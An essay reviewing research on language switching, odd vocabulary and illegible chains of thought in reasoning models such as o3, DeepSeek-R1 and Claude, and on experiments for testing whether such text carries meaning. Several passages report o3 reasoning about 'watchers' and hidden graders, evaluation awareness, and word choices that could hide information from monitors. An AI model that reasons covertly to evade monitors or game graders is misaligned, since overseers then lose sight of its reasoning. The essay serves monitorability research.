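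The model uses its own trace as input, so a switch might still work as a different kind of signal. For instance, an English word in a long Chinese passage could be easier for later layers to locate. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by replacing the word with a Chinese synonym and checking whether later tokens still depend on that part of the text.

Identity doesn't explain a model's switching either, because a model isn't a member of a community and has no family to accommodate. It could still imitate switches that people made for social reasons, but the pattern would then come from the training data and wouldn't serve its original purpose.

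A smaller difference is that a model doesn't have to pronounce words. The Czech speakers tended to choose whichever language had the shorter word, but using fewer tokens affects a model's reward only if the developer penalises length or the trace is close to a limit.

The biggest difference is that a model also uses its trace as working memory. In Fedorenko and colleagues' view, a person can work out the next step of a problem without putting it into words, whereas a model has to write down some steps of a long calculation. Switching languages in a trace can therefore affect the reasoning more directly than switching in conversation. The closest human parallel to the counting puzzle is probably a bilingual person doing a calculation on paper in two languages.

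### Human experiments that could work on models

Several of the human experiments need only small changes.

| Human experiment | Version for a reasoning model | What it could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching on command (Meuter and Allport) | Force switches in both directions at matched points, then measure accuracy and the probability of later tokens | Whether switching itself disrupts reasoning |
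| One language for each picture (Kleinman and Gollan) | Keep each technical term in one language, or vary it at random | Whether consistency matters more than the amount of mixing |
| Guessing the missing word (Myslín and Levy) | Hide the switched word and have bilingual readers guess its meaning | Whether models also switch at unexpected meanings |
| Matched Chinese sentences (Calvillo and colleagues) | Translate switched words back and compare them with matched words the model didn't switch | Whether surprisal predicts switches better than entropy does |
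| New number facts (Spelke and Tsivkin) | Train on new facts in one language and test in both | Whether changing language gives access to different knowledge |

Researchers would have to measure probabilities, accuracy or the number of extra tokens the model needs instead of reaction times, because a standard model takes about as long to produce a surprising token as an obvious one.

Li and colleagues forced QwQ-32B-Preview to switch languages, which is close to an experiment on switching on command, but they didn't measure how much switching in each direction hurt its performance. Research on people also suggests that findings from forced switches may not apply to natural ones. *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load* (2026) argues that voluntary switching may use a different control strategy, rather than just a weaker form of the one people use on command.

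Marchisio and colleagues' small study of Command R is a partial version of the forum study, but it didn't match the switches with similar words elsewhere. A larger study could also add up the probability of a meaning across both languages. For example, if "undefined" has a probability of 30% and its Chinese equivalents have 50%, the meaning has a probability of 80% even though the language is uncertain. A human guessing game can't separate a speaker's uncertainty about meaning from uncertainty about language this precisely, because researchers can't measure the speaker's probabilities directly.

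Researchers could also test whether models' switches are predictable. In *¿Sabes si viene un code-switch?* (2026), bilinguals read or heard real sentences that began in Spanish, with the last word missing. Given enough context, they could predict whether the speaker would switch to English. Myslín and Levy's listeners showed a similar ability without being asked to predict switches. Their first guess at the missing word was in English 38.4% of the time when the word was English, and 23.6% when it was Czech. The same test on reasoning traces would show whether models switch where bilingual people would expect.

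## Odd vocabulary and unreadable text in reasoning

Some traces from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, are hard to follow even though nearly every word is English. One includes "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". Researchers need experiments to find out whether such words contribute to the model's reasoning.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the legibility of a trace from its coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. Dense shorthand can have full coverage despite low legibility, and a trace in simple English can still leave out an important step.

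### What o3's odd words seem to mean

Many of the known examples come from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They looked for words far more common in o3's reasoning than in ordinary web text. On graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common, so the odd words weren't limited to tests of deception.

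METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, found similar language in GPT-5 and in the programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The "illusions" example below is from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the others are from o3.

| Word | Example | Apparent sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| watchers | "appear plausible to watchers" | People or software that may check the model's work |
| vantage | "They can inspect vantage of conversation" | A view or record |
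| overshadow | "This overshadows user instruction" | Override |
| illusions | "banned crates or code illusions" | Code that only looks valid |
| marinade | "they parted disclaim marinade" | None that anyone has identified |

"Watchers" keeps close to its ordinary meaning. The meaning of "illusions" is less stable, since "code that only looks valid" makes no sense in another trace, which has "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test". "Vantage" is sometimes used as a verb, as in "they vantage—they escalate—they disclaim". "Marinade" seems the least likely of the four to have a private meaning. Of its 114 occurrences in the published traces, 100 were in the exact phrase in the table, and a word that nearly always appears in one fixed phrase can add little meaning of its own.

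### Familiar words with new uses

In March 2026, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya described on OpenAI's alignment research blog how some of this vocabulary had developed. They studied versions of o3 saved during a stretch of reinforcement learning before any safety training. In five test scenarios, the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first and became more common. The words also came to refer more often to something outside the scenario's story, such as a hidden grader. The authors conclude that the words changed meaning during training.

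The evidence that "watchers" took on a new meaning is weaker than the evidence that the model used it more often. During the same training, the model reasoned more about how someone might be grading or monitoring it. If "watchers" always meant "whoever is checking", it would refer to hidden graders more often just because the model discussed them more. The researchers also tracked "reward", an ordinary term for the same subject, and its use shifted in the same direction. A better test would have readers define "watchers" in early and late passages about the same thing.

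The word "Redwood" is a clearer case. METR reported that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in an evaluation but attributed the test to other organisations, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya doubt that this was always a factual mistake, because the model they studied seemed to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, it used the word more often than "OpenAI".

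A shift like this is harder to notice than gibberish. A sentence about Redwood reads as normal English, and a monitor would take it as a claim about a real organisation. "Marinade" stands out at once, but OpenAI's researchers found "watchers" and similar terms only after extensive manual review.

Later models add limited evidence. METR's excerpts from GPT-5 include fragments such as "Ear illusions" and "Now sedation", and long rows of dots. A commenter on 1a3orn's essay *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025) noticed that nearly every row had exactly 16 dots. A model can't keep count with rows that are always the same length, although METR had cut some of the dots for brevity. METR also examined 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found some evidence that odd language was less frequent, but drew no firm conclusion from so few. GPT-5 may have learned its odd wording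 from o3, since developers often train new models on older models' traces. If so, the two models aren't independent evidence that reinforcement learning produces such language.

### Private meaning, habit or cue

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange traces, including deliberate concealment, and most of the debate concerns three of them.

The first explanation is that the model has found a better language for its task. A few words take on special meanings, which drift further from English until the whole trace is in a code that helps the model reason. Schoen holds a milder version, comparing o3's text from before safety training to hurried personal notes in a shorthand that only their writer can read. The consistent meanings of "watchers" and "Redwood" support the milder version. The "marinade" line fits neither version, because four of its eight words are "illusions", and a compact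 code wouldn't use half its length to repeat one word.

Text that looks normal could also carry private meaning. A commenter on the essay points out that a model could write that it plans to be "firm", "robust", "sound" or "reliable", and that a choice among eight such words could encode three bits of hidden information. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning, so there is little reason for a model to develop a second code on top of them. He adds that models have difficulty hiding messages in text even when researchers try to teach them to.

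The odd words may also be habits with no function, which 1a3orn calls spandrels, a term from evolutionary biology for by-products of useful traits. RLVR could reinforce an odd word along with the good reasoning before it, as it can with language mixing. Caleb Biddulph argues in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that many reasoning patterns are leftovers of training that the model doesn't use to reach its answer. Meta's report on CWM, a code-writing model, gives some direct evidence. Gibberish became rarer early in reinforcement learning, because it usually earned less reward, then increased again after some gibberish attempts succeeded.

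If an odd word went unpunished but had no connection to success, it would become more or less common only by chance. A word that became thousands of times more common than in web text therefore probably accompanied success. For example, it might appear mostly in long attempts, which also succeed more often.

Jose and Schoen both favour a position between these two. They suspect the odd words aren't part of the reasoning but still help, perhaps because each extra token gives the model another round of computation. This would fit the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, in which unrelated filler made some models more accurate.

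The words might also work as cues. Adele Lopez, another commenter, describes silently repeating "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind for mathematics, and suggests that certain tokens could do the same for a model. 1a3orn proposes that filler pushes stale reasoning further back in the text and makes room for a new approach. In one o3 trace, a long run of "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" ends with "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back." before the model returns to the task in fairly clear English. Li and colleagues made a similar suggestion about QwQ-32B-Preview's complete changes of language. But something has to follow any loop that ends, so the sequence alone doesn't show that the loop helped.

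The odd wording and the repetition in o3's reasoning may have different causes. Schoen has since attributed most of the extreme repetition to safety training, which came after the reinforcement learning and included fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Transcripts from before that stage contain the shifted words and broken grammar but much less repetition. If this is right, reward for correct answers produced the shorthand, and safety training made the traces harder to read by adding most of the extreme repetition. An explanation of word choices like "watchers" would then do little to explain repetition like "illusions illusions".

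### Jose's study and the second provider

Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (October 2025) covered 14 reasoning models and reported that they produced unreadable reasoning before readable answers, except for Claude. It also reported that accuracy fell by 53% when models had to answer from only the readable parts. These results suggested that unreadable reasoning was normal and that models depended on it.

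One DeepSeek-R1 trace includes the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern", along with a fragment of what looks like Vietnamese. This looks more like a random selection from the vocabulary, whereas o3 keeps reusing a small set of words.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2026) suspected that the illegible text came from a problem with the servers running R1. R1's weights are public, so many companies host it, and some set it up badly. Jose had used OpenRouter, which forwards requests to such companies, and the R1 requests had gone to a provider called Targon. Nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with another provider, Novita, on 100 questions from GPQA Diamond without their answer choices, with three attempts at each. GPT-4o scored every trace for illegibility, with higher scores for harder-to-read text.

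| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (re-run) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | about 60 | 0 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No Novita trace scored above 5, and the three that scored 5 were repetitive or awkward rather than gibberish. Both providers seem to have used the same reduced numerical precision (8-bit), so precision can't explain the difference.

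The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's server was the faulty one. If Novita had been running a damaged copy of R1 that happened to write more clearly, it should have done worse than Targon, but it gave more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones. The difference in correct answers could be due to chance, since it is only about one standard error if we treat the roughly 300 answers from each provider as independent. The difference in incorrect answers is about three standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's.

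These questions were difficult even for Novita, whose overall error rate was 28.8%. Hard questions lead to longer traces, which give a faulty server more chances to insert a bad token. The server could therefore produce a link between difficulty and unreadable text even if the model's reasoning didn't change. Anthropic's serving fault of August 2025 had already shown that a configuration error can put foreign characters into fluent text.

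### What Jose conceded and still defends

Jose found the re-run "pretty convincing" and accepted that bad servers had contaminated the R1 results, so the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose had chosen providers by OpenRouter's labels and now thinks it would have been better to compare the model's performance on each one. Jose also acknowledged feedback that the grader had given inflated scores to some traces that were hard to follow but still legible.

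Jose still defends the evidence that models get some use out of unreadable reasoning, and thinks, without much confidence, that the results for Alibaba's Qwen models depend less on the provider. In reply to the accuracy comparison, Jose argues that unreadable text could help a model and still be worse than readable text. For example, a model might solve 30% of problems when it has to stop before an unreadable passage, 50% when it writes the passage, and 60% when it reasons clearly. The passage would then raise accuracy by 20 points over stopping early, but leave it 10 points below clear reasoning. Nostalgebraist agreed with the distinction, and had meant only that the gibberish was worse than legible reasoning. Nostalgebraist suspects that it was also no better than nothing, but didn't test this.

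The 53% fall comes from comparing accuracy with the passages to accuracy with nothing in their place, so the re-run doesn't directly refute it. But deleting passages also leaves a broken text that the model would never have written, which could lower accuracy whatever the passages contained. Jose raised this problem before the paper came out, in a comment on 1a3orn's essay, and expected removal to make performance worse, "though not much worse". A 53% drop is hard to reconcile with that expectation unless the deletions themselves did damage.

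Jose also generated 100 traces for each of 100 questions and compared the readable traces with the unreadable ones. Overall, legibility barely correlated with accuracy. On many individual questions, more legible traces were either more or less accurate, which could mean that unreadable text helps with some problems. However, about five in 100 questions would show a significant correlation by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so only a much larger number would be evidence that it helps.

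*What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) describes difficulty reproducing unreadable reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model to judge legibility. Different judges disagreed, and they may have penalised Chinese words that made sense in context. If so, some of the "illegible" text in these studies was ordinary language mixing. In a further experiment, QwQ was given complete traces and then answered. Less legible traces led to correct answers more often, but the effect disappeared after an adjustment for length.

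### Why Claude's traces read more like English

When Jose's paper came out, Claude seemed to be the exception. Some people suspected this was because Anthropic rewarded readable reasoning in training or showed users an edited version.

Schoen argues for the first of these. Anthropic has said that it directly supervised Claude's reasoning during reinforcement learning until the Claude 4.5 models, and that those models still trained on traces from earlier ones. It also disclosed that some later training accidentally exposed the reasoning to the system that assigned rewards. On this view, no Claude model shows what happens when training rewards only the answer, so Claude's clear English is not evidence that reasoning is readable by default.

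Nostalgebraist thinks that o3 is the exception. Traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi are also much closer to ordinary English than o3's, and some of these models are more capable than o3. A model that starts reinforcement learning with a clear style may keep it. Schoen replies that nobody outside these companies knows what pressure they applied to the traces, so the models are not evidence either way. Nostalgebraist thinks this makes Schoen's theory hard to test, since an unreadable trace would support it and hidden training could explain away any readable one. Schoen also found that fine-tuning on traces seems to have made o3 less readable, which complicates the dispute.

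To settle this, researchers would need to train several copies of the same starting model with the same reward for right answers, giving only some of them examples of clear reasoning. Comparing finished products isn't enough. Sullivan and Koller's thirty small runs come closest so far, but their models were far weaker than o3 and never developed a vocabulary like o3's.

The reasoning of newer Claude models has also become harder to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and more full of jargon than earlier models' reasoning. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes a passage of the card that reports illegible reasoning during long attempts in a few training environments. In these cases the model used invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis, and usually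 returned to a more normal style shortly before it called a tool or answered a person.

Much of the card's sample can be decoded, though it looks like gibberish at first. It seems to be about a solitaire game like FreeCell, in which the player can park cards in a few empty cells. At one point the model lists {6♠}+2, then {6♠ 9♥}+1, then {6♠ 9♥ 4♣}-FULL. This makes sense if there are three cells, the number counts the free ones, and "FULL" means none are left. Elsewhere, with three cards parked, the model gives a limit of 1 for a "chunk". That matches the usual FreeCell rule that a player can move as many cards together as there are free cells, plus one.

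The sample also contains rows of skull emojis, a long scream and the German word "verdammt" ("damn"). The skulls mostly follow moves that don't work, so they may be a kind of label. The German word also comes at a dead end, so it is one of the few language switches that occur where people in the model's training texts might express frustration. Belshaw is inclined to call all this compression rather than a language, and the parts of the sample about cards support that.

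### Whether weaker models can use the traces

Researchers can check whether another model can use a reasoning trace, instead of asking a judge whether it looks readable. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) did this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* with 84,396 traces from 12 open models. The problems came from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic section of the American law school admission test.

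They cut each trace at many points and had two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, finish the problem from each partial trace. Their main score, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy across all the cuts. If a small model solves 20% of problems after seeing a quarter of each trace, 40% after half, 60% after three-quarters and 80% after the whole trace, the score is 50%.

Another score measures how evenly the help is spread, using the entropy of the points at which the small model first gets the right answer. With 50 possible points, the score is 0 if the first correct answer always comes at the same point and 1 if every point is equally likely. If half the first correct answers come at the first point and half at the last, the score is ln 2 / ln 50, or 0.18.

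These are the results for half of the models, with 1 as the best rank:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for short traces | Rank for transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues write that the best-performing and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer. This is true of GPT-OSS-120B but not of Kimi-K2-Thinking or DeepSeek-R1, which were among the most accurate but ranked first and third for transfer. The correlation between accuracy and transfer was only −0.39.

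Length seems to matter more. Across all 12 models, the published ranks for short traces and for transfer have a correlation of about −0.8, so models that wrote more were generally more helpful to the small models. When the researchers adjusted for length, the ranking still agreed fairly well with the original (0.73). To check whether small models were just copying an answer already stated in the trace, they left out every partial trace that contained the answer. This gave a similar ranking, with an average correlation of 0.84. The choice of small model made little difference.

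A trace can transfer poorly without containing odd language. Schoen and colleagues didn't find o3's vocabulary in GPT-OSS-120B, so that model's low rank probably reflects skipped steps. In Emmons and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of coverage more than of legibility. The transfer study also used only problems that all the large models had solved, so it left out failed attempts, where unreadable text may be most common. Its most relevant result for monitoring is that transfer scores helped predict how well weak models could check reasoning in mathematics and logic, though they were less useful for reasoning that depended on facts.

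Researchers could apply the same method to language mixing. If a small model can't read Chinese, a trace that switches into Chinese should stop helping it at that point, and translating the Chinese lines should restore the benefit. The translation step isn't possible for "marinade", because the word has no agreed translation.

### Separating meaning from noise

The explanations for odd words make different predictions about what happens when researchers change the words and let the model continue.

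| If the odd words are | Delete them | Swap in unrelated words | Swap in plain English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A private language | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds, if the paraphrase is right |
| A useless habit | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds |
| A cue for a way of thinking | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Accuracy may fall |
| Extra time to compute | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Accuracy holds, if the length is the same |

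Deleting the odd words is the simplest test, but deletion alone can't show whether they carry private meaning, act as a cue, or give the model extra computing time. It can also miss meaningful words. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on answers to mathematics problems. Traces often repeat information, so a model can recover what a deleted step contained from another step. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect of deleting odd words with the effect of deleting ordinary words from the same trace. If both effects are equally small, the test gives no reason to think that the odd words carry less meaning.

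Paraphrase tests meaning more directly, but someone has to know what the words mean. A language model that rewrites a confused passage may supply the missing reasoning itself, and accuracy would then hold even if the original was noise. It may also erase a word's special sense, for instance by turning "Redwood" into "Redwood Research". One safeguard is to show the paraphraser only the odd passage, not the problem. A bilingual person can check paraphrases of Chinese words in an English trace, so this test is much more reliable for language switches than for o3's vocabulary.

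Resampling compares many attempts at the same question, some with the odd words and some without. The model wrote all of them, so none has the unnatural gaps that deletion leaves. But the attempts can differ in other ways, such as length or an early mistake that leads to both confusion and a wrong answer. Continuing one trace many times from just before the odd word removes differences in the earlier text. This fails if the model uses the word in every continuation.

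Researchers should run the model on a second provider before any of these tests, since looking for meaning in text that a broken server produced is pointless. They have to compare accuracy as well as legibility to know which server is at fault. However, two providers can share the same faulty software, and outsiders can't choose another host for a closed model. The o3 transcripts came from research with OpenAI, and the odd words increased gradually over training, which a badly configured host wouldn't explain. GPT-5.3-Codex's non-Latin words are harder to judge, because a second server would probably reproduce both the sensible substitutions and the loops.
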